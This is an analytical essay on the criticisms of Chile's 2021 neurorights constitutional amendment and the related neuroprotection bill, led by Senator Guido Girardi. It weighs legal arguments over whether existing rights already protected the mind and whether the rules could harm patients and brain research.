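# Criticisms of Guido Girardi's neurorights approach and Chile's constitutional reform

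## What Girardi proposed and what Chile enacted

Neurorights are proposed legal rights meant to protect the brain and mind from misuse of neurotechnology, which includes devices and methods that record or change brain activity. In October 2021 Chile became the first country to give brain activity special protection in its constitution. Senator Guido Girardi led the campaign for the amendment with Rafael Yuste, a neurobiologist at Columbia University. Some lawyers, doctors and philosophers, many of them Chilean, think the amendment was a mistake.

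Three different texts are called neurorights in this dispute, and a fair criticism of one may not apply to the other two. Yuste's group promotes a list of five rights. Chile enacted a much shorter text, Law 21.383 (the 2021 amendment), which added a paragraph to Article 19, number 1 of the constitution. Chilean senators also introduced a separate bill in 2020, number 13.828-19 (the neuroprotection bill), to regulate neurotechnology in detail.

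### From a conference to a campaign

The simplest example of the technology is a consumer electroencephalography (EEG) headset, which picks up the brain's electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026) points out that anyone can already buy portable systems for measuring stress and poor concentration. Girardi later sued the maker of one such headset. A brain-computer interface also turns the recorded activity into commands for a device. *Neurorights in the Constitution* (Ruiz, Valera and colleagues, 2024) describes interfaces with which patients move a cursor, spell out words or steer a wheelchair. It also cites a study in which researchers used recordings from inside the skull to restore communication to completely "locked-in" patients, who are aware of their surroundings but have lost control of their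 muscles. Other devices change brain activity. Doctors treat Parkinson's disease, for instance, by stimulating deep brain structures through implanted electrodes.

Girardi, a former leader of the Party for Democracy, chaired the Senate committee that coordinates the Congreso Futuro, a yearly public conference on science and technology. Yuste spoke there in January 2018. He and Girardi met in January 2019 to explore a constitutional amendment, according to *Neurorights in Chile*, a timeline from the Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste chairs. Ruiz and colleagues, who took part in later discussions, also begin their account at the 2019 conference, where Yuste warned politicians that technology could now read emotions, thoughts and the unconscious directly in the brain.

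Yuste already had a programme. In 2017 he and the Morningside Group, a circle of researchers in neuroscience, artificial intelligence and ethics, had published a short article in *Nature* urging that neurorights go into international treaties. The five proposed rights are:

- mental privacy, meaning protection of the data that devices take from a person's brain;
- personal identity, against technology that could alter a person's sense of self;
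- free will, so that people's decisions remain their own;
- fair access to mental augmentation, so that enhancement does not create a new inequality;
- protection from algorithmic bias, in particular bias built into the software that neurotechnology runs on.

### The case for acting early

In late 2020, the two men warned Girardi's committee about the neurotechnology that companies were building, though Yuste said no product then on sale was worrying. They said Facebook was working on an interface that would let people type by thinking. Its first stage, moving a cursor, already existed. The next stages were to handle a vocabulary of a hundred words and then a thousand, by which point the device would be extracting part of what was in a person's mind. They said Facebook and Microsoft had each put a billion dollars into the field in the previous year. They also warned that a connection that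 carries information out of a brain might in time carry information in.

Yuste then pointed out that only consumer protection law, which has minimal safeguards, would govern the sale of a brain-computer interface in Chile. He wanted the state to treat such products as medical devices and require the kind of free and informed consent that doctors must obtain for an organ transplant, instead of a click to accept the terms, as with an app.

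Girardi mostly argued that legislators should act early, because an industry is hard to limit once it has formed around a technology. His example was the digital platforms. Legislators had not regulated them in time, he said, and by 2020 it was almost impossible to control how they captured personal data. He also told the Senate that Chile's digital television law was obsolete by the time Congress finished it. The senators' motion added a historical argument that new technology has produced new rights before and could do so again. The modern right to privacy dates from an 1890 article by two American jurists, and the right to control one's personal data grew out of European laws and rulings that responded to the arrival of automatic data processing. It is a good argument, but the second example can also be used against it, since the motion describes control over one's data as an expression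 of human dignity, a much older principle.

Girardi also made claims that his case did not need. In December 2020 he told the Senate that Elon Musk's company Neuralink had built an interface that transmits thoughts from one person to another. The motion he had signed two months earlier describes Neuralink's August demonstration more soberly, as a wireless device recording the neural activity of a pig as it ran about its pen. Ruiz and colleagues, two of whom do research with such technologies, think it quite difficult to change someone's behaviour significantly with an interface that the person does not suspect. The precautionary argument still holds, because it requires only that decoding keeps improving and that legislatures are slow.

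Girardi, now a former senator, has since broadened his concerns to include attention-capturing algorithms. In a June 2026 CNN Chile interview, *La derecha está enganchando con la amígdala de la gente* (2026), he warned of a "neuropopulism" in which these algorithms keep people's brains in a state of fear.

### The motion and its setting

Between the first meeting and the first draft, Chile went through a political crisis. On 18 October 2019 protests broke out in Santiago against the government of President Sebastián Piñera, with looting and arson, and a week later more than 1.2 million people marched peacefully against inequality. On 15 November Congress agreed to hold a referendum on rewriting the constitution. Ruiz and colleagues raise the possibility that the moment helped neurorights, because some politicians saw a chance for a "maximalist constitution" that would contain every possible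 right. But Yuste and Girardi had been discussing an amendment for months before the protests. Senator Francisco Chahuán wanted to proceed regardless of the coming rewrite, and Senator Carmen Gloria Aravena hoped the reform would prompt the drafters of a new constitution to think about the future.

On 7 October 2020, five senators (Girardi, Chahuán, Juan Antonio Coloma, Alfonso De Urresti and Carolina Goic) filed the constitutional motion, bill 13.827-19. The full text is in *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), a compilation of the papers and debates by Chile's congressional library, the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile. The five proposed rights appear in the motion's explanatory preamble, but not in the clause that the senators asked Congress to adopt.

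That clause linked physical and mental integrity to the enjoyment of one's identity and freedom. It barred any authority or individual from using technology to increase, diminish or disturb a person's integrity without due consent, and it left ordinary law to set the limits of the right and the conditions for consent. Yuste told the committee that "psychic integrity" was meant to sum up privacy, freedom, consent, dignity and identity, which legislation would spell out. On that reading, the clause implied the first three of the five rights, but fair access to augmentation and protection from bias are hard to find in it.

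Witnesses soon pointed out problems with the text. María Teresa Muñoz, a vice-rector at the Universidad Católica del Maule, observed that a ban on disturbing someone's integrity without consent seems to permit disturbing it with consent. Paulina Ramos, a bioethics lawyer who later co-wrote the article by Ruiz and colleagues, asked why the text belonged in number 1 of Article 19, on life and integrity, rather than number 4, on privacy. Ciro Colombara, a lawyer who supported the reform, replied that reading a person's mind invades privacy, but that making the person think, want or feel something goes further and affects integrity, because the victim loses the capacity to decide. He acknowledged that this was debatable.

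The Senate approved the motion in principle by 37 votes to none on 16 December 2020. Senator Huenchumilla voted in favour but had doubts, and he urged the committee to hear from specialists in constitutional law. Senator Insulza shared his doubts and abstained at first, then changed his vote.

### How the text became general

In January 2021, President Piñera, Girardi and Coloma proposed competing amendments. Piñera's was a single sentence that did not mention the brain. It said that scientific and technological advance would be at the service of people and would respect their life and their physical and mental integrity. Girardi proposed a right to "cerebral inviolability", under which nobody could access, record or intervene in neural activity except in cases set by law and with the consent of the person or a representative. He also wanted to add mental privacy and neural data to number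 4. Coloma proposed protecting identity and freedom against alterations from any kind of medical intervention.

Girardi's version would have come close to a free-standing neuroright. In April the committee instead adopted a compromise that government officials had worked out with the senators' advisers. It opened with Piñera's principle and ended with a reference to brain activity. Diego Izquierdo, chief of staff to the science minister, said the aim was a general rule that would cover every possible case without disturbing other constitutional guarantees. Lorena Donoso, who teaches law and technology at the University of Chile, advised against even adding the word "mental" beside "physical and psychic", because interpreters might then conclude that the text was only about neurorights. Girardi praised the breadth of the wording, and Yuste said the changes made the text stronger and more precise.

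Belisario and colleagues argue instead that the proposal shrank because legislators found it too hard to define concepts such as mind or thought. That difficulty may have played a part, but the wish for a broad, technology-neutral rule is much more visible in the committee's hearings.

The Senate approved the text in detail by 39 votes to none in April 2021, and the Chamber of Deputies approved the reform in general by 143 to none, with one abstention. Both votes easily exceeded the required two thirds of each house's sitting members. Belisario and colleagues find the near-unanimity worrying because they see it as a sign that there was no substantive debate. This seems a fair description of the Senate floor in December 2020, where many of the speeches were congratulatory, but it is less fair to the committee, which argued about wording and placement.

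### What the amendment requires

The official gazette published the law on 25 October 2021. The new paragraph, in Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.383* (2021), has two sentences. The first requires scientific and technological development to serve people and to respect life and physical and mental integrity. The English translation that Ruiz and colleagues print leaves out "mental". Under the second sentence, the legislature must set by law the requirements, conditions and restrictions for using science and technology on people, and the law must especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it.

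The last part became firmer after the committee's April text, which required the future law only to "tend especially" towards safeguarding brain activity and did not mention restrictions.

The enacted paragraph does not mention neurorights, mental privacy, free will, augmentation or bias. The Neurorights Foundation describes the amendment as enshrining neurorights, while Belisario and colleagues conclude that it created no specific new human right. Their conclusion is closer to the wording alone. But the amendment does name brain activity in the same provision as the right to life. The motion's sponsors chose that place partly because people can defend the rights in it through a protection action, a fast court procedure against violations of constitutional rights. Some critics still call the amendment redundant, including Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák (2021) in *Acerca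 de la necesidad de proteger constitucionalmente la actividad e información cerebral*.

### The neuroprotection bill

Girardi designed the amendment to establish the basic right and the neuroprotection bill to develop it by giving neural data a legal status equivalent to that of organs. The committee therefore debated them together, and witnesses quoted the bill's 2020 text at length.

That bill contained much of what the constitutional text lacks. It defined neurorights as new human rights protecting the privacy and mental integrity of persons, conscious and unconscious, from abusive uses of neurotechnology. It also required the state to promote equitable access to advances in the field. It defined neural data as information obtained, directly or indirectly, from the activity patterns of neurons. Pedro Maldonado, who headed the neuroscience department at the University of Chile, thought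 this definition too narrow because some techniques track blood flow in the brain instead, and a company could use them to get around the law.

In the summary by Ruiz and colleagues the bill looks more like product regulation. People would be free to use neurotechnologies within the limits of the constitution and the law, but anyone proposing a neurotechnology for use in Chile would first have to register it, with all its intended uses, at the Institute of Public Health, the body that registers medicines and medical devices. The institute could restrict or prohibit a use on any of four grounds:

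- its objective is to influence people's conduct without their consent;
- it exploits the weaknesses of specific groups;
- it extracts data without the user's explicit consent;
- it harms the neuroplasticity of certain groups, especially children and young adults (neuroplasticity is the brain's capacity to reorganise itself).

The bill's consent rules depend on what the technology is for. Doctors and researchers would follow the rules that already apply to them, chiefly Law 20.584 on patients' rights and duties. A company selling to consumers would need their free, informed, written consent to the specific application before use. The bill's effect on treatment and research alarmed doctors.

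Liability follows the same division. Medicine and research would stay under the general rules. For commercial products, the producer, importer and administrator of the technology would be jointly and strictly liable, so an injured consumer could claim from any one of them without proving negligence. For example, a Chilean who bought a foreign headset could sue the importer in Chile instead of pursuing the manufacturer abroad.

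None of this is in force, according to the most recent account, an article by Belisario and colleagues that was ready by July 2025 and published in 2026. They describe the bill as still pending and unlikely to be revived, and note that the president had not renewed its urgency, which Chile's executive uses to speed a bill through Congress. The Neurorights Foundation reports in its timeline that lawmakers approved a law on personal identity, free will and mental privacy in September 2021. That is hard to reconcile with a bill still pending years later, and the entry may refer to a vote at one stage of its passage.

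## Whether existing rights were already enough

The neuroprotection bill has stalled, so Chileans have gained only what the amendment's two sentences add to their existing rights. Many critics think the amendment adds little or nothing. Chile's constitution already protected physical and psychic integrity, private life and personal data, and international treaties protect privacy and freedom of thought. The dispute is over whether those rights left a gap and, if so, whether the constitution was the place to fill it.

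### The burden of proof

*Novel Neurorights* (Bublitz, 2022) is the fullest statement of the objection, but it addresses the five proposed rights rather than Chile. Bublitz calls for an end to the lobbying for those rights but declines to say whether the amendment was sensible, because he is not familiar with Chilean law. (He dates the change to December 2020, when the Senate had approved the motion only in principle.) His argument therefore needs some adapting before it applies to what Chile enacted.

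Yuste's group argued that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does not address the risks of neurotechnology because nobody in 1948 could have foreseen it. Bublitz, a legal scholar at the University of Hamburg, agrees that nobody could have foreseen it but rejects the conclusion, because lawyers draft human rights in abstract terms so that they cover unforeseen cases. A right to private correspondence, for example, did not lapse when people stopped writing letters. The declaration's concern for dignity, integrity and health does not depend on the means of attack, and courts and UN committees keep reinterpreting the later treaties to fit new circumstances.

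Anyone who wants a new right must first establish what the current law is and show where it fails. Bublitz thinks Yuste's group proposed its five rights without doing either. He finds it hard to see which actual cases would be decided differently under those rights, or whether the new outcomes would be better. This is a good test for Chile's amendment too.

He sets a high standard for new human rights because of rights inflation, the worry that declaring too many human rights weakens all of them. Human rights override ordinary political interests and restrict what a democratic majority may decide, and they would lose that force if every important interest became a human right. Strict rules on neural data could also obstruct useful research, and a strong right to mental privacy could keep evidence from the police.

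A campaign for new rights can also directly damage existing ones. *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* (Spichak, 2025) quotes the human rights lawyer Susie Alegre, who points out that campaigners begin by conceding that present rights do not cover the conduct they fear, which gives "a kind of a free pass". She would test the limits of existing rights in court before asking for more. This danger seems more concrete than rights inflation, because inflation is hard to observe. Bublitz himself admits that Jeremy Bentham's attack on the French declaration of 1789 has not aged well.

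### Alston's criteria

To decide which interests deserve the status of human rights, Bublitz uses criteria that the lawyer Philip Alston proposed in 1984. Among other things, a new human right should:

- reflect a fundamentally important value;
- be relevant across a world of different value systems;
- fit with existing human rights law without merely repeating it;
- be capable of winning very wide international agreement;
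- be precise enough to create identifiable rights and duties.

Bublitz considers mental privacy important and precise enough, but argues that it fails as a new right because it repeats existing law. Several treaties protect privacy in general, and a general right covers particular applications, such as privacy in the bedroom or privacy of the mind. The 1890 article on privacy that the Chilean senators had cited in support of new rights mentions a person's "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions", so Bublitz reads the right as having covered thoughts from the start. It is still unclear how far mental privacy extends, for instance when the police have a legitimate reason to intrude, but declaring the right again would not settle that.

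The proposed right to free will is not precise enough. Yuste's group wants people to have "ultimate control" over their decisions, but philosophers have argued for centuries about whether anyone has it, and judges would have to take a side. If every decision results from causes that began before the person was born, nobody has ultimate control, and if some decisions have no such causes, they look like chance. Bublitz thinks a right against manipulation would make more sense, and he allows that existing law on manipulation may be unsystematic and have loopholes. But lawmakers would then need a theory of which influences are permissible, which the proposal does not provide.

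The other three proposed rights also fail. "Identity" could refer to a person's character, to group membership or to being the same person over time. Disagreement about enhancement is too deep to support an international right to it. Algorithmic bias is a problem of artificial intelligence in general, and most of it has nothing to do with brains.

Ienca (2021) applies a similar list of tests in *On Neurorights*, although he had proposed new rights himself. In 2017 he and Roberto Andorno concluded that existing human rights were necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and they named four more: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Their case for mental privacy is a fair reply to the bedroom comparison. People have little or no conscious control over much of what a device records, so they cannot withhold it the way they can keep quiet about a thought.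 But that could equally be a reason for courts to apply the existing right to privacy more strictly.

By 2021 Ienca regarded this kind of updating as the default. He warned that rights inflation reduces human rights to rhetoric, and he wanted a neuroright to count as new only if it passed tests like Alston's. He left open whether any would, though he also concluded that neurorights do not merely repeat existing law. Four years later he told Spichak that he was agnostic between new rights and new readings of old ones. He calls the Chilean Senate's approval of the reform the most important national development in the field but does not assess whether Chile needed it. He also notes that the 2017 *Nature* article by Yuste's group, which greatly influenced Chile, did not give the theoretical justification for the rights it proposed or define their limits.

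### Are neural data special?

Bublitz argues that if neural data are sensitive in the same way as health records, bank records, search histories and phone location logs, they belong under the rules for sensitive data and need no separate framework. Anyone who claims that they differ in kind has to prove it, and assuming it without proof is neuroexceptionalism. The European Union's data protection regulation already restricts the processing of health and genetic data, which covers much of what devices take from the brain. If some of it falls outside those categories, he suggests, lawmakers could simply add "neurodata" to the list.

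The demand for proof continues. In *Neurotecnología, neuroderechos y neurosis de los derechos*, a newspaper column from November, de Lora (2026) asks whether anyone can trace neural data to an individual the way they can trace DNA.

However, genetics also suggests that lawmakers can give one kind of data its own rules without claiming that it is beyond comparison with the rest. Ienca points out that UNESCO's declarations on the human genome in 1997 and on genetic data in 2003 introduced a right not to know one's own genetic information. To justify such rules, lawmakers have to show the particular problem that the data raises.

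Rules about the brain may also cover too little. Nita Farahany, a legal scholar at Duke University who supports new protection, told Spichak that any biometric data deserve more protection when a company uses them to infer a person's mental state. A watch that infers stress from the pulse collects no neural data, but its maker may learn much the same thing as it would from such data.

Most of Bublitz's detailed criticism does not apply to Chile's amendment. Because Congress left the five rights out, judges do not have to define free will or identity. The amendment extends an existing right instead of declaring new ones, so rights inflation is less of a concern. The objection that rights take decisions away from elected majorities is weak here because the amendment requires Congress to legislate. Lawyers also debated the Chilean wording in committee, which weakens Bublitz's complaint that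 neuroscientists drew up the five rights without grounding in human rights scholarship.

His demand for proof of a gap in existing rights still applies in full, since the constitution the sponsors were changing already protected psychic integrity. The charge of neuroexceptionalism applies in a milder form, because the amendment singles out brain activity for special protection when it could also have named genetic or medical information. His ridicule of the comparison between data and organs applies only to the neuroprotection bill. People can copy data but not a kidney, and the main fear about a trade in organs is that financial pressure will drive people to sell parts of their bodies.

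### The argument from Chilean law

Zaror Miralles and colleagues argue that Chilean law already protected brain activity and neural data before the reform. Article 19, number 1 of the constitution guaranteed "physical and psychic integrity". They reason that brain activity falls under one of those two words whether it is a physical or a psychological process, so a third party who disturbed it was already violating the constitution. Number 4 of the same article protects private life and, since 2018, personal data. An older statute, Law 19.628, defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person. Neural data fit that definition and also count as sensitive data, which receive the law's highest protection.

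They also think the reform could do harm. In their view, the motion's original clause would have made an abusive law harder to challenge, but Congress dropped it. However, the enacted text mentions only "scientific and technological development" and does not specify who must comply. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, and it matters because people can enforce the text through a protection action. They also worry that free-standing neurorights would be cut off from the case law on privacy and integrity and become weaker as a result. That concern applies more to the five proposed rights than to a paragraph inside number 1.

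López Silva and Madrid (2022), in *Acerca de la protección constitucional de los neuroderechos*, start from similar premises but judge the reform much more favorably. They regard constitutional guarantees as principles that contain many unstated rules, which interpretation brings out over time. To them, the 2018 clause on personal data seems sufficient to cover neural data, and they find no clear technical justification for the reform. Yet they think Congress drafted it well by leaving out "mental integrity" and "cerebral indemnity", whose meaning scholars still dispute, and by placing the text in number 1, which ties the mind to the integrity of the whole person. They note that the amendment leaves the specific rights and their limits to ordinary law, and they suggest requiring a larger majority to pass it. If the legislature does not define those rights and limits, they expect the courts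 to do so.

*A Situated Approach to Neurorights Legislation in Chile* (2025) advises against creating new fundamental rights wherever a country can protect the mind without them, which it treats as a separate question for each legal system. It concludes that existing Chilean law gives enough protection in most relevant cases. It also finds that the Chilean proposals moved during the debate from a universal model towards one that fits local law, though not far enough.

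The answer can differ in other countries. López Valle (2026), in *Neurodireitos, agência humana e direito fundamental na Constituição brasileira*, concludes that Brazil must add neurorights because its constitutional rights to free expression, freedom of conscience and privacy are insufficient. None of those rights expressly protects psychic integrity, as Chile's constitution does, which may explain part of the disagreement. If so, Chile was a rather poor candidate to go first, because it already had an express guarantee that other countries lack.

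### Looking for the gap

Yuste told Spichak that some of the criticism was poorly informed, that existing rights and privacy laws do not cover brain data adequately, and that some critics may have industry funding. The experts Spichak interviewed said they had received no money from neurotechnology companies, and such funding would not by itself make their arguments wrong.

The evidence for Yuste's claim about coverage comes mostly from international law. Yuste, Genser and Herrmann set out the five rights at more length in *It's Time for Neuro-Rights* (2021), which, according to Ienca, also praised Chile as the only country with both a proposed law and a proposed amendment. The three then reviewed seven human rights treaties for the Neurorights Foundation and concluded that the treaties protect brain data too little and that the world needs amendments or new rights. But if the complaint is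 that the treaties do not mention brain data, Bublitz has already answered it. The treaties do not mention email either, and they would have a gap only if, on a reasonable reading, they permitted a harmful act.

The UN Human Rights Committee holds that states may not limit freedom of thought under any circumstances, but Ienca observes that the right's scope and content are largely unexplored. López Silva and Madrid make a related point at the end of their article, despite finding the reform unnecessary. They say the law of privacy and free thought has dealt with outward conduct and neglected the mental processes that come before anyone expresses an opinion. They call the amendment fortunate to the extent that it corrects this. The uncertainty is real but smaller in Chile than elsewhere, because "psychic integrity" already refers to what goes on inside a person, so the amendment saves a Chilean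 judge one step of interpretation.

Existing rights leave a more practical gap in consumer contracts. The Neurorights Foundation surveyed 30 user agreements for consumer neurotechnology and found, as Spichak reports, that 29 give the company rights over the user's data that would let it sell the data. A right to privacy helps little if the user has waived it by accepting the terms. Even Zaror Miralles and colleagues doubt that such consent is a sound basis for using personal data, because the contracts are one-sided and users are worn out by requests for permission. They accept that a revised data protection law might need special rules for neural data, for example on what companies infer from it. There is common ground here, but the problem is one of consumer and data protection law, it also affects other sensitive data, and the amendment only instructs Congress to deal with part of it.

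Girardi compares neurotechnology with social media, which he thinks legislators regulated too late. Critics answer that the harm from neurotechnology is still science fiction. Zaror Miralles and colleagues point out that the *Nature* article itself said it would be years or even decades before brain-computer interfaces became part of daily life. They quote Rómulo Fuentes, a neuroscientist at the University of Chile, who doubted in 2021 that anyone was close to recording enough brain activity to decode or alter a thought. Bublitz suspected in 2022 that widespread human rights problems were another decade away, which left time for a thorough debate.

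The two sides are partly talking about different things. Technology that reads thoughts may be far off, but companies already sell headsets that record brain signals, on the kind of terms the foundation found. The comparison with social media holds for these headsets, because the collection of personal data escaped control there too. But it supports regulating products quickly, not necessarily amending the constitution. Chile passed the amendment in about a year, while the bill that would regulate the products has stalled.

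The newest defence, *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* (Zhukoff, 2026), leaves individual rights aside and reads the text as a claim of "cognitive sovereignty", meaning the state's authority over the mental life of its population against foreign technology. Chile imports most of its neurotechnology, and North America had about 55% of the world market in 2024. Chileans also remember American interference in their politics and the psychological torture of the Pinochet dictatorship. Congress put the amendment beside the right to life, and Chile has restrictive abortion laws, which Zhukoff takes as a sign that the amendment extends state authority more than personal freedom. Zhukoff does not say that the drafters intended this, and concedes that the Supreme Court reasoned from individual rights when it applied the amendment in the Emotiv case.

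Zhukoff's theory is not a very convincing account of the text. The sponsors chose number 1 for a plainer reason, which was access to the protection action. Zhukoff also describes the amendment as prohibiting specified intrusions into the brain, which fits the draft Girardi proposed in January 2021 better than the paragraph Congress enacted. The theory has a real difficulty behind it, since Chileans buy these devices from foreign companies that are hard to sue. But Chile could already regulate what companies sell on its territory, and the bill's rule making importers liable would address the difficulty directly. Zhukoff also warns that a state could use cognitive sovereignty to justify controlling its citizens' minds. An individual right to privacy or integrity offers some defence against that, and Chileans had both rights before 2021.

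## Whether the rules could harm patients and brain research

Some doctors fear that Chile's rules could harm patients, because many of those who most need neurotechnology cannot consent to it.

The hardest cases are patients with disorders of consciousness, in which brain injury leaves awareness absent, reduced or hard to detect. Ezer, Wright and Fins (2020) define two of these disorders in *The Neglect of Persons with Severe Brain Injury in the United States*. Patients in the vegetative state may have open eyes but show no evidence of consciousness, while those in the minimally conscious state show slight but definite behavioural evidence of awareness. A doctor who relies on behaviour can miss awareness in a patient who cannot move.

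Brain scans can find some of these people. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* (Rohaut, Eliseyev and Claassen, 2019) describes the first published case, a patient who had been unresponsive since a traumatic brain injury. Researchers asked the patient to imagine moving, and a functional MRI scan, which tracks blood flow in the brain, showed that the patient was following the instruction. According to *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026), up to one in four patients diagnosed as vegetative may be conscious in this hidden way, and professional societies now recommend routine testing for it.

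### Fins's argument

Joseph Fins, an American physician and ethicist, has worked on behalf of such patients for years. *Giving Voice to Consciousness* (2016) discusses their rights through the story of Maggie Worthen, a young woman with a severe brain injury, and the mother who cared for her. In a 2023 lecture reported by The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, Fins described an unresponsive patient who regained limited consciousness after neurotechnological procedures and "told his mother that he loved her."

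His criticism of Chile, *The Unintended Consequences of Chile's Neurorights Constitutional Reform* (2022), depends on the difference between negative and positive rights. A negative right is a right not to be interfered with, such as a right that nobody record or alter one's brain activity without consent. If a patient cannot consent, a strict version of that right bars doctors from using a scanner or an implant, as well as barring companies from collecting the patient's data. A positive right is a right to be given something or enabled to do something. Unresponsive patients also need positive rights, to a proper diagnosis and to a means of communicating.

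Fins takes his standard from the capabilities approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. They hold that justice depends on what people are actually able to do and be, so a formal freedom is worth little to someone who lacks the means to use it. Freedom of speech, for example, does nothing for a person who has no way to communicate. Applying this to health care, Fins argues that a neurorights law would have to:

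- balance negative and positive rights in a way that furthers human capabilities;
- look to the future, but with knowledge of the science it regulates and without science fiction;
- be specific, because generalities lead to conceptual confusion and to lawsuits that could delay research;
- fit with established international law on disability and human rights.

He finds that Chile fails these criteria and calls its reforms "vague and premature", a phrase Ruiz and colleagues mistakenly credit to Bublitz. He advises other countries not to adopt them. He still sees a possible role for a broader version of neurorights that includes positive rights.

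Fins is most likely criticizing the 2021 amendment, which Congress made to the old constitution, though this is not obvious from what he says. His abstract refers to provisions proposed for a new constitution, and in an interview for Carnegie Council's *Neuroethics* he connected his article with the September 2022 plebiscite, in which voters rejected a new constitution. But the rejected draft did not include neurorights, according to Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini (2023), in *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation*.

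The first criticism has less force than the example of the unresponsive patient suggests, because the amendment itself prohibits nothing. Even the much stricter draft that Girardi proposed in January 2021 would have let a representative consent for the patient. But Fins is right that the amendment is lopsided. It requires Congress to protect brain activity especially, and although it also requires science to serve people, a patient would find it hard to claim a brain scan on that basis.

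The second criterion is a stronger objection to some of what Girardi told the Senate than to the wording Congress adopted. Fins does not oppose acting early. In the Carnegie interview, he called "anticipatory governance" very important, though he did not think the threat was immediate. On the third criterion, constitutions are usually general, and Congress deliberately made this text general. But the worry about lawsuits is reasonable, because Chileans can sue directly under the text through a protection action.

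The fourth criterion is more complicated, because disability law also gives reasons for strict consent rules. Bariffi (2026), in *Mind, machine, and the law*, notes that doctors and institutions once imposed lobotomies, electroconvulsive therapy and confinement on disabled people in the name of care. The UN disability convention of 2006 responded by requiring informed consent, and it favours helping disabled people make their own decisions over having someone else decide for them. That is a good rule for most people, but nobody can help an unresponsive patient decide until a scan or an interface makes communication possible, and someone else has to authorise the scan. A law that follows the convention would still need an exception for this first step.

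### What happened after 2012

Ruiz, Ramos Vergara and colleagues (2021), like Fins, make a prediction about neurorights. In *Efectos negativos en la investigación y el quehacer médico en Chile*, they base it on what an earlier Chilean law did to research. Article 28 of Law 20.584, the patients' rights law of 2012, barred people with a psychological or intellectual disability from scientific research if they could not express their wishes. The ban was meant to protect them from abuse, but critics warned while Congress was debating the law that it would exclude them from studies of their own diseases.

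To measure the effect, the doctors counted the clinical trials that the Institute of Public Health approved each year from 2006 to 2019. They included trials on:

- dementias, including Alzheimer's disease;
- Parkinson's disease, Huntington's disease, epilepsy and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control movement;
- depression, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia;
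- fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability.

The combined number dropped abruptly in 2012, and for some conditions it fell to zero. The article charts the yearly numbers but doesn't give the drop as a percentage or test it statistically.

A before-and-after comparison can show that trials fell at about the time the law came out, but other things may have changed that year too. Drug companies might have moved their trials for commercial reasons, for example. Where a disease has only a few trials a year, the number can also reach zero by chance. It is also slightly awkward to attribute the low total for 2012 to the law, because that total includes almost four months before the law came out on 24 April.

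The doctors do offer a useful comparison with trials on multiple sclerosis, which did not fall noticeably in 2012. People with that disease can generally express their wishes, so Article 28 should not have affected them. A general retreat of drug companies from Chile is therefore an unlikely explanation, though companies could still have cut back on psychiatric and dementia drugs in particular.

More direct evidence comes from ethics committees, which rejected projects citing Article 28, sometimes on a mere suspicion that participants had a disability. Investigators also had to test older volunteers' capacity to consent, which excluded people who wanted to take part. The doctors add that Fondecyt, a state research fund, awarded only three regular grants for work on schizophrenia and psychosis between 2012 and 2020. They do not give the number for earlier years, so this figure cannot show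 a decline.

This evidence makes it likely that the law reduced research, but it is unclear by how much. Much of the damage seems to have come from how committees interpreted the law. Most people with depression can say whether they want to join a study, so Article 28's wording did not exclude them. If cautious committees applied a fairly specific rule to people it didn't cover, they might also interpret the amendment's vague instruction to protect brain activity too broadly. This seems to be the best reason for doctors to worry about the amendment itself.

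A second law, Law 20.850, made the holder of a trial's authorisation liable from 2015 for any harm that occurred in connection with the trial, even if the trial did not cause it. The law presumed liability unless the researchers proved otherwise, and the time limit for suing began only when the harm appeared. A university could in principle face a claim over a drug's supposed side effect many years after a trial ended. The number of multiple sclerosis trials, which had not fallen in 2012, fell from 2015.

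In 2021 Congress replaced Article 28 through Law 21.331, on rights in mental health care. *Chilean neurorights legislation and its relevance for mental health* (Cornejo-Plaza, 2023) quotes the new wording, which lets researchers include adults who cannot consent if the condition that prevents consent is a necessary characteristic of the group under study. Researchers must show a potential direct benefit to the participant and minimal risk, and they need approval from an ethics committee and the regional health authority. People with neurodegenerative or psychiatric diseases may also consent in advance. The wording therefore allows some research on people who lack the capacity to consent, although Cornejo-Plaza describes the new law as still not allowing it.

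Researchers also may not enrol a patient whose condition is treatable until they can obtain consent. Ruiz and colleagues report that ethics committees blocked the collection of clinical data and blood samples from patients with lung disease caused by hantavirus, because these patients were temporarily unable to consent. The disease comes on suddenly, so researchers cannot ask for consent beforehand. The researchers won on appeal.

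Under the new Article 28, a study that scans minimally conscious patients could probably go ahead if it might help those patients. A trial of an implanted interface would be harder to approve, because brain surgery is hard to classify as minimal risk. This would still be true if Chile repealed the constitutional amendment.

### What the bill prohibits

The doctors feared that the neuroprotection bill would repeat the mistake of 2012. Article 3 of the version the senators filed in 2020 prohibited using neurotechnology or any other device to intervene in neural connections or intrude into the brain without the free, express and informed consent of the person or user, "even in medical circumstances". The bill defined neurotechnology as all non-drug devices, methods and instruments that allow a direct or indirect connection with the nervous system.

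Ruiz and colleagues pointed out that a literal reading of the rules would prohibit treatments that doctors have used for decades. Electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to cause a controlled seizure, is the most effective treatment for several serious psychiatric illnesses. Some patients who need it or deep brain stimulation cannot consent because they have psychosis or dementia, so a representative or relative currently consents for them.

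Surgery raises the same problem. During some operations, anaesthetists record brain activity and stimulate the cortex to check that the patient's movement and sensation remain intact. A patient who arrives unconscious after a stroke or a serious accident cannot agree to this in advance.

Locked-in patients, who include some people in the late stages of ALS, would need a brain-computer interface to say whether they want one. The doctors warned that Chile would become the only country where these patients could not have the device.

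This was a fair criticism of the 2020 text, which did not allow for a representative's consent, but the bill has since changed. In 2023 Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini quoted a reworded definition of neurotechnology and cited it as Article 3, which had previously contained the ban. Ruiz and colleagues themselves, in their 2024 article, summarise the bill as leaving treatment and research under the ordinary consent rules. If that summary is accurate, a relative can still agree to electroconvulsive therapy and anaesthetists can keep monitoring unconscious patients.

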